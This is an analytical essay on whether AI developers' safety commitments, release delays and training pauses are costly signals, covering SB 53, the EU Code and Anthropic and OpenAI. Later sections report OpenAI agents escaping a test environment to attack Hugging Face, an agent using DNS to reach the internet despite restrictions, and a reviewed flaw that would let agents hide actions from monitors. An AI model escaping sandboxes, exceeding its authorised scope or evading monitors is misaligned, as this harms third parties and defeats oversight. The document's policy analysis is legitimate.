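The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a framework on ten subjects and comply with it. The subjects include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights.

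The developer has to describe its approach to each subject, but the Act doesn't specify what that approach should be. It sets no capability threshold of its own and never requires a pause. A developer can therefore comply by making weak promises and keeping them.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company amend a promise, release a model the next day and publish the amendment four weeks later. That would be risky, because the company must also publish a report with each new model summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took under the framework, which could reveal the change. Anthropic's earlier voluntary promise to publish changes before they took effect was stricter.

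The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer has followed its framework. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, but breaches of the framework are not, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework could still be fined.

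The state can act on a breach only after someone notices it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Act protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but those summaries are confidential.

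### What a breach costs

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

For the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes.

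Suppose that releasing a model a month early, in breach of the framework, is worth $100 million, and that the state has a 20 percent chance of discovering and punishing the breach. The expected fine for one violation is then $200,000. The state would have to prove 500 separate violations for the expected fine to equal the gain, or 50 under the original maximum. The Act does not specify how to count violations, so a court might find several in one release, but probably not hundreds.

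In the pledge model, such a fine adds almost nothing to r, which is what a developer loses by changing or breaking a promise. If 10 units of gain stand for $100 million, the expected fine is 0.02 units. The doubter, the proceeder and the pauser all still sign when r rises from 0.5 to 0.52. A developer that left its promises unchanged when SB 53 took effect would therefore have given outsiders little evidence that it meant them.

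A breach would also bring bad publicity, legal fees and perhaps the disclosure of internal documents, which could hurt a large company far more than the fine. But a developer can avoid most of these consequences by amending its framework first.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to publish one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The document covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system, and describes Anthropic's safeguards and how the company would respond to an incident. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

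Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy overlap on how the company tests models for biological and nuclear dangers and what protections it then applies. The compliance framework went further on cyberattacks, which SB 53 lists, when autonomous, among the catastrophic risks a framework must address. The voluntary policy in force that December had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, only a commitment to keep investigating them.

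Elsewhere the voluntary policy goes beyond anything the law obliges Anthropic to write.

| Subject | What SB 53 requires | What Anthropic's voluntary policy has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a model | Nothing | A pause if safeguards fell behind; since February 2026, a delay in two narrower situations |
| Reporting risks from internal use | Confidential summaries to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Public Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover risks more broadly |
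| Outside review | A description of how the company uses third parties | Reviews of Risk Reports at the request of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the reviewers |
| Future safety work | Nothing | A public roadmap with dated goals |

The promise to delay could cost Anthropic more than any other. When SB 53 took effect, the company's voluntary policy still contained the old pledge to pause, which the company removed 54 days later. A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic had kept the pledge out of the enforceable document because it already doubted it would honor it.

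The dates are only weak evidence for that conclusion, because Holden Karnofsky had been arguing for the removal for about a year. SB 53 would not have prevented the removal, even if the old policy had been Anthropic's official framework under the law, because Anthropic satisfied the 30-day rule by publishing its reasons along with the new text.

*Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes the company as saying that under the law, transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is fair, but a company can still abandon them openly, and it can satisfy the rule with a vague justification like those several developers gave in their changelogs before the law required one.

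It is also unclear how far a company can limit its legal exposure by labelling one document as its framework. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, a definition that could also cover the Responsible Scaling Policy. And the ban on misleading statements applies wherever a company makes them. If Anthropic's voluntary policy described a safeguard that the company knew it wasn't using, keeping that policy separate from the framework would be a poor defence.

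Anthropic's support for SB 53 is some evidence that it was willing to be bound by law. It endorsed the bill on 8 September, before it passed (Anthropic, 2025). It later said that developers should be transparent about how they manage the risks the law covers, and praised the law for letting them choose their methods. But legislators had already reduced the penalty before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic was also already publishing much of what the bill required, so complying would require fewer changes from it than from a rival with no framework. A company that cared only about its competitive position might therefore have endorsed the bill too.

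### OpenAI before and after

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework and therefore violating SB 53. In May, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties.

This sequence is closer to the natural test than Anthropic's, because OpenAI changed how it presented its commitments after someone had tried to enforce them. But the European Union was also about to begin enforcing its own rules on AI models, which gave OpenAI another reason to write a document for regulators. OpenAI said that the older document includes practices the law doesn't require, but this is hard to interpret without knowing which practices it meant. They may be expensive safeguards that OpenAI wanted to be free to drop, or routine internal procedures that no regulator had asked about.

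OpenAI had been less supportive of the law. In August 2025, it warned Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. OpenAI's position is weak evidence about its view of risk, since a company that feared catastrophe could still prefer one national law to fifty state ones.

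### Why a careful company would also promise less

Lawyers usually advise clients to promise as little as possible in a document that a court can enforce. Suppose a developer uses ten safeguards and has a 95 percent chance of carrying out each one perfectly over a year. If it makes all ten binding, it has about a 40 percent chance of breaking at least one promise. If it makes only three binding, the chance falls to 14 percent. The developer may sincerely intend to carry out the other seven and still leave them out of the document.

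Anthropic had an accident of this kind when it finished a round of tests three days late. Under SB 53, a similar lapse could be a violation if the deadline were in the company's official framework.

Outsiders should therefore expect nearly any developer's legal document to be shorter than its voluntary one. If 80 percent of worried companies and 90 percent of unworried ones kept the two documents separate, doing so would be only weak evidence that a company was unworried, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

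Outsiders would learn more from knowing which promises a company had left out. Fear of an accidental breach is a good reason to omit a testing deadline or a claim that a filter will block nearly every attack. It is a weaker reason to omit a promise to stop, which a company can nearly always keep. A lawyer could still object that nobody can say exactly when a model has reached the trigger for stopping, but the developer could then define the trigger more precisely. Dropping the whole promise instead would give outsiders more reason for suspicion.

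### The choice to sign the European code

Developers had a more visible choice over whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter matters only to developers of the most powerful models, which the EU AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Companies that decline to sign must still obey the Act, but have to show their compliance in some other way. Signing therefore offers a clearer route to compliance and probably less scrutiny, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

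By the start of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed in full. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

The companies that signed the Code in full had quite different attitudes, so a full signature is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and compared the frameworks it required with its own policy. OpenAI announced its decision alongside plans to expand in Europe. Google signed but complained that the Code and the Act could slow down European AI, and objected to departures from EU copyright law and to rules that might expose trade secrets. Mistral's chief executive had joined other European business leaders that same month in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years.

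xAI's choice is easier to interpret because it treated the chapters differently. The company said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far. Its objection was therefore mainly to the other chapters. But its signature was a poor guide to what it would do next. Within weeks, xAI published the finished safety framework in which it dropped its earlier commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards.

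Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did, so its refusal to sign any of it is some evidence that it also objected to the safety terms. Suppose a company that objects only to the copyright terms has a 40 percent chance of refusing everything, and one that also objects to the safety terms has a 90 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is then 2.25, and an outsider who started at even odds would put the chance that Meta objected to the safety terms at about 69 percent.

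Meta could have disliked the safety terms without thinking AI is safe. It was then releasing the weights of its leading models for anyone to download, and a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. The safety chapter would therefore have been a greater burden on Meta than on a company selling access to a closed model, even if both had the same fears. Meta may also have wanted to oppose European regulation for political reasons, though its American rivals faced the same political pressures and signed. Fourteen months later Meta signed the White House Accord, which nobody could enforce. Both decisions are consistent with a company avoiding binding terms, whatever it believes about the danger.

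The choice has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, since the Code remains voluntary.

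For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million. With the same 20 percent chance of punishment, the expected fine could reach $120 million, more than the $100 million gained by releasing the model early. In California, the expected fine was $200,000. A company that ignored the Californian penalty might therefore take the European one seriously, if it expected the Commission to impose a fine near the maximum.

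If developers rewrite promises because of enforcement, the changes would probably appear in the months before August 2026. OpenAI's governance document dates from that May, and in June xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with a general statement about systemic risks. Both changes fit the idea that companies word their promises more carefully when a regulator will soon read them. Neither shows how worried the company was, and developers were revising their frameworks often anyway.

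xAI's unexplained revision also raises a question under Californian law. If xAI was a large developer under SB 53 and had made material changes, it owed the public a justification within 30 days, though it may have published one after Zhu's count ended in July.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The watchdog group The Midas Project argued that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was also a legal matter, because SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own framework. It said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the group believed the framework called for.

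In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The company maintained that only models able to work independently for long periods needed the safeguards. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing long tasks unaided.

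Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording OpenAI called ambiguous didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have settled the question before the release.

SB 53's distinction between statements and conduct could decide such a case. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed its interpretation, the good-faith exemption would probably protect its statements about compliance, but it would not protect the release itself if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards. A developer can reduce this risk by writing promises that allow several readings, so the law may encourage developers to make promises too vague to be informative.

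Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company chooses its own plan, may change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it. OpenAI could have amended its framework before the release and published a justification. Perhaps it didn't because it had always read the framework its own way, noticed the problem too late, or thought an amendment would attract more criticism than a dispute about wording. Any of these could be true whether or not OpenAI feared that the model would misbehave.

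The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed.

### A lawsuit under older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident that July. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

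The state relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, although the case seems to fit SB 53. The summary of the claims in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) does not include a breach of SB 53. The Next Web had reported in August, citing Politico, that the attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Other incidents can qualify if they cause catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

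The state is seeking a penalty of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI has told the Attorney General that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But the state has also asked the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender profits from the alleged misconduct. Either order could cost the company far more than a fine.

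An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. No court had ruled on the allegations by mid-November, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

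If the state wins, the ruling will show that a developer's public assurances can have legal consequences even when they are outside its SB 53 framework. Breaking a voluntary promise would then carry more legal risk than it appeared to when the company made it. Amending the promise first, or never making it, would carry no added risk, so the ruling might lead developers to publish less about their safeguards without making them any less careful.

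On 21 August, three months before the suit, OpenAI proposed toughening SB 53 so that it also covered models still in training or under evaluation and required developers to monitor them for serious incidents. A company worried about risk would want such a rule, but so would a company under investigation that hoped to appear cooperative. OpenAI also made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it had little chance of passing quickly. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the amendment failed. If it had promised in its own SB 53 framework to do so regardless, it would have exposed itself to a penalty that its rivals did not face.

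## Finished models held back and training runs paused

When a developer holds back a finished model or stops a training run, customers can't buy the model, expensive chips may sit idle, and rivals get time to catch up. These immediate losses are sunk costs in Fearon's sense, and the developer can't recover them by revising its safety commitments.

That doesn't make every delay a sign of worry, because companies also delay products for ordinary reasons. An outsider who wants to learn about a developer's beliefs from such an act can ask four questions:

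- What did it cost?
- Can outsiders see what the developer would otherwise have done?
- Did an incident, a customer or a government force it?
- Would a developer that wasn't worried about catastrophe have done the same?

The likelihood ratio depends mostly on the answer to the last question, and the other three questions help to answer it. A company that lost very little, or had no choice, behaved as an unworried company would have. If nobody outside the company has seen the original schedule, the company can describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure.

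### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training a chatbot called Claude. Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Perrigo estimates in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME, that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Many people in AI safety took it as a signal that Anthropic put safety ahead of money.

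*Decoding Intentions*, CSET's 2023 report applying costly signalling to AI, interpreted the delay in much the same way. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. The report treated the lost revenue as an installment cost, since Anthropic kept losing sales while it waited and could not win them back later. It contrasted the delay with OpenAI's system card on GPT-4's risks, which OpenAI could publish alongside the launch without giving up any sales.

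Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The comparison enraged Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2024), and Toner says it brought the board's conflict with him to a head. His anger suggests he expected people to believe the comparison, though it doesn't show it was right.

Some critics doubted that the delay had slowed anyone down, because OpenAI employees may already have heard what Claude could do. Nobody has established that they had, and even an ineffective delay can reveal a company's sincere worry. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the delay was the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

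The figure of billions also depends on hindsight, because in 2022 nobody knew how many people wanted a chatbot. If Amodei had seen a 10 percent chance that an early release would be worth $5 billion, and otherwise expected it to be worth nothing, he would have been giving up $500 million on average. That is still a lot for a company of 50 people, but it is a tenth of the loss estimated in hindsight.

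Anthropic also gained from the delay. Its reputation for caution mostly survived as it raised more than $7 billion and grew to about 500 employees. Co-founder Jack Clark told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". A company that believes this can regard a delay partly as an investment. Amodei was still citing the delay in Anthropic's favor in February 2026, the month the company dropped its pledge to pause. In an interview covered by Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he called the decision to delay "very commercially expensive" and said he had feared starting an arms race.

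Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for what it would otherwise have done, and a startup of that size might have struggled to serve millions of users. But there had been no public incident, and no customer or government is known to have asked it to wait. Most companies that saw no danger in a race would probably have tried to sell the product. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were worried in 2022, although they may weigh that worry differently now that the company has thousands of employees and large investors.

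### Acting without a promise

Anthropic had not yet published a safety framework when it held Claude back, so the delay reveals more about how much harm it expected than it would have if Anthropic had promised to stop. In the pledge model, suppose going ahead is worth 10 to a company. If it has promised nothing, it stops only if it thinks the marginal harm is above 10. If it has promised to stop and would lose 3 by breaking its word, it stops whenever it puts the harm above 7. If the penalty is 10 or more, it stops even if it expects no harm at all. A kept promise therefore reveals less about the harm a company expected when the penalty for breaking it is larger.

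Most kept promises reveal even less, because the conditions that would trigger them are never met. If no model reaches the threshold in a given year, the doubter, the proceeder and the pauser all keep their pledges without giving anything up, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. An outsider who reads that a company fully complied with its framework that year learns almost nothing about how it would behave under pressure.

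Outsiders have to allow for what a company gains by being seen to hold back. If a voluntary delay earns goodwill worth 4, the company will delay whenever it puts the harm above 6. A delay the company keeps quiet about is therefore better evidence than one it advertises, though outsiders will rarely hear of it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

*The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also turn flaws into working attacks with little human help. Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a group that included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so they could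 repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

The restriction lasted until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class that anyone could use. Anthropic said new guardrails would prevent misuse of the model's dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public.

On 21 October, Amodei replied to Encode's Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic's handling of a leaked draft bill. He listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. On the restriction, *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting until June.

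Anthropic's published test results support the claim that it was ahead. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, its Mythos Preview scored 77.8 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but the gap is large.

The security concern probably delayed the release by less than the full four months. Developers normally spend some time testing a new model and preparing it for customers, and outsiders don't know how long Anthropic would have needed for this anyway. If that work would have lasted until the announcement in early April, the delay was the nine weeks from then until the public release.

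A company that keeps a model from the public can still get some value from it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company plans to use only internally. A developer can use such a model to write code and do research, so it loses sales and publicity but may keep much of its technical lead. Withholding a model from customers therefore does nothing to prevent AI from speeding up AI research, which is the risk that worries some people most.

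### Scarce chips, publicity and powerful partners

R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that Anthropic may have restricted Mythos partly because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent software such as OpenClaw, and the head of its coding product said the company managed capacity "thoughtfully". Its chat service had been available 98.73 percent of the time over the previous 90 days, or down for about 27 hours.

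Scarcity would explain why Anthropic limited access, but it explains the choice of customers less well. A company with too few chips could raise its price and sell to whoever paid it. Anthropic instead offered its partners $100 million in credits and asked them to look for security flaws. R&D World sees this as sending scarce capacity to the most valuable business customers, and some of the partners were valuable. Anthropic could have been motivated by both scarcity and security. The scarcity explanation would be stronger if Anthropic had acquired much more capacity shortly before June, and weaker if capacity was still tight when the new guardrails were ready.

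Others suspected a publicity stunt, since a warning that a product is too powerful to sell makes unusually good advertising. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion in 2019, when it held back its language model GPT-2. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, still isn't sure whether OpenAI's decision was marketing, though he leans towards genuine worry. He distinguishes the two cases because OpenAI didn't know what GPT-2 could do, whereas Anthropic described specific abilities it had tested.

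Specific claims are riskier to fake than vague ones. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's account in *Claude Mythos* because the company had publicly identified numerous bugs and the largest technology and security firms were cooperating with it. If the claims had been false, he argued, those firms would soon have found out. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticized Anthropic for not comparing Mythos with standard tools for finding flaws and not reporting how often it raised false alarms. Her criticism casts doubt on how far ahead of existing tools the model was, but a company could sincerely fear a model it had measured badly.

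*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, notes that a model supposedly too dangerous for the public went to forty companies and then leaked, and that Anthropic called for a slowdown three days after moving to sell shares. The essay doesn't claim that the warnings were marketing, because the timing can't prove intent. The leak suggests that Anthropic's control of access was imperfect, but it doesn't show that the company didn't care about controlling access.

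No government appears to have forced the restriction in April. The Trump administration was then trying to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company said it was trying to work with officials on the security problem. Washington intervened later. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a changeable policy that reflected anxiety about China and uncertainty about what the technology could do. Anthropic suspended models that summer to comply with export controls, so outsiders learned nothing from the suspension about the company's own fears.

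A developer that didn't think AI threatened civilisation could still have had reason to restrict Mythos. The model could find flaws in software made by Amazon and Google, which had both invested in Anthropic. Selling it to the public might have led to many thefts and lawsuits and angered Anthropic's partners.

Restricting Mythos is stronger evidence that its developer thought the model would be dangerous in attackers' hands than that the developer fears an AI catastrophe. Suppose a developer that thought the model dangerous in this way had an 80 percent chance of restricting it, and one that thought it harmless had a 20 percent chance, mostly because it wanted publicity or lacked chips. The likelihood ratio would be 4, which would move an outsider from even odds to 80 percent confidence that the developer thought the model dangerous. If a developer that fears an AI catastrophe had an 80 percent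 chance of restricting the model, and one that fears only lawsuits and angry partners had a 50 percent chance, the ratio would be 1.6, and an outsider starting from even odds would reach only about 62 percent confidence that the developer fears a catastrophe.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work several times between July and September 2026. The first pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

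| What OpenAI held back | When | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks after the July attack | The attack | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The attack and early test results for a model called Astra | The run restarted under new security rules |
| Astra work that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August | OpenAI's own tests of Astra | Work resumed in stages, and Astra came out on 3 September |
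| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | An agent that reached the internet | Training resumed, except for the model involved |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Internal safety tests | OpenAI shelved the planned release |

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which excludes the value of the delayed research. If 100,000 chips had sat idle for two weeks, at an assumed $2.50 an hour each, the idle time would have cost $84 million. The real figure could be much lower, since OpenAI could use the chips for other work.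 Work on products for customers also continued.

OpenAI gave a more useful figure for monitoring. Systems that watch its models for unauthorised behaviour now add roughly 20 percent to the computing that the monitored models use when they run. This recurring expense will continue after public attention has moved on, when an unworried company would be tempted to cut it. Outsiders could learn more from whether OpenAI is still paying it in two years than from a two-week pause, but they would need access to records that the company doesn't publish.

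Outsiders can't tell how long the pauses delayed Astra, because neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the delay gives the planned release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later.

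When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, it was partly keeping a promise. Its framework required stronger safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and the company acted before it was sure that Astra had reached that level, which is more cautious than waiting for a firm result. But OpenAI also decided for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It released Astra two days later.

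OpenAI's evidence for this judgement included a test with traps based on the Hugging Face attack, which gave a model the chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, tried to reach the traps in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI designed and graded these tests, and a model that behaves well in a known kind of trap may behave differently elsewhere.

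OpenAI's message was different at launch. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls Astra a "generational leap" that might mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). CSET had warned that signals sent together can contradict or reinforce each other. Here, the warning that Astra was dangerous enough to justify a delay may have helped persuade customers that the model was powerful and worth buying.

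### Before and after an incident

A pause after a public incident reveals less about what a developer believed beforehand, because even an unworried company has strong reasons to stop. It needs to find out what went wrong, reassure its customers and avoid a second attack while regulators are watching.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company was worried before anything happened. In a quiet quarter, a worried company has a 30 percent chance of pausing its training and an unworried one a 3 percent chance. A pause then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the outsider's estimate to 81 percent. After a public attack, the chances of a pause might be 95 percent for a worried company and 70 percent for an unworried one. The ratio is then about 1.4, and a pause raises the estimate only to 37 percent. Carrying on regardless would be much stronger evidence, lowering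 the estimate to about 7 percent.

An incident can also change what the company believes. A source told Axios that the attack had begun a broader shift in thinking at AI developers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said researchers were finding that the problem was more widespread than they had thought. If so, OpenAI's August pause may accurately reflect how worried it was in August but not how worried it had been in June.

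OpenAI's safeguards before the attack are better evidence of its earlier view. OpenAI says it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. This suggests it thought an escape from the unmonitored runs was unlikely, or not worth monitoring for. This is evidence about only one risk, because a company can be very worried about AI in general and still misjudge where the danger will appear.

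Altman presented the pause as consistent with what OpenAI had believed all along. He wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic had also reported models escaping from test environments, but its agents had not carried out a publicly known attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face. The companies' different decisions may therefore reflect the pressure on each company, or its confidence in its safeguards, more than its fear of catastrophe. Both were preparing to sell shares, which gave them reasons to avoid both another incident and a long delay.

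### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was searching for the writer of a blog post as part of a training task, and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it discovered that DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses, could still reach the internet, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After receiving the answer to a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from its task.

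OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but the model bypassed its restrictions during a training run. The run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own defences to look for others.

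This pause is probably better evidence of OpenAI's private view of risk than the one in July, because it was broader and followed a far less damaging incident. An agent had asked a chatbot for help with a quiz, which did not force OpenAI to stop work across its research programme. An unworried developer might have closed the gap, restarted the run and told nobody. But the pause still came after an incident, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack, so a second serious escape could have harmed it far more than the first.

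OpenAI also said that it would not resume training the model involved, even though its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. Fixing the network fault didn't require abandoning the model, so the decision suggests that OpenAI distrusted what the model had learned. The evidence for this is stronger if OpenAI gave up months of work on a leading model than if it gave up a small experiment, but OpenAI didn't disclose the size of the loss in its account of the incident.

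On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI resumed its own training three days later. The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

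OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and reported one of them, in a widely used data compression tool called Brotli, to its maintainers. The pause is hard to dismiss as a gesture, because the company found real weaknesses and published some of them. But the findings don't show that OpenAI feared a catastrophe, since any software company would want to repair such flaws.

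OpenAI first made the restart public on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before, METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI therefore chose when the pause began, what would end it and whether it had met that condition.

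### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary of the report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Outsiders have a better idea here of what would otherwise have happened, because the report gave the planned release month. The cost is less clear. OpenAI could keep selling the original Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue a better version would have brought in and some of its lead over rivals. That loss could be large if customers were about to switch to a competitor, or small if they were satisfied with the original.

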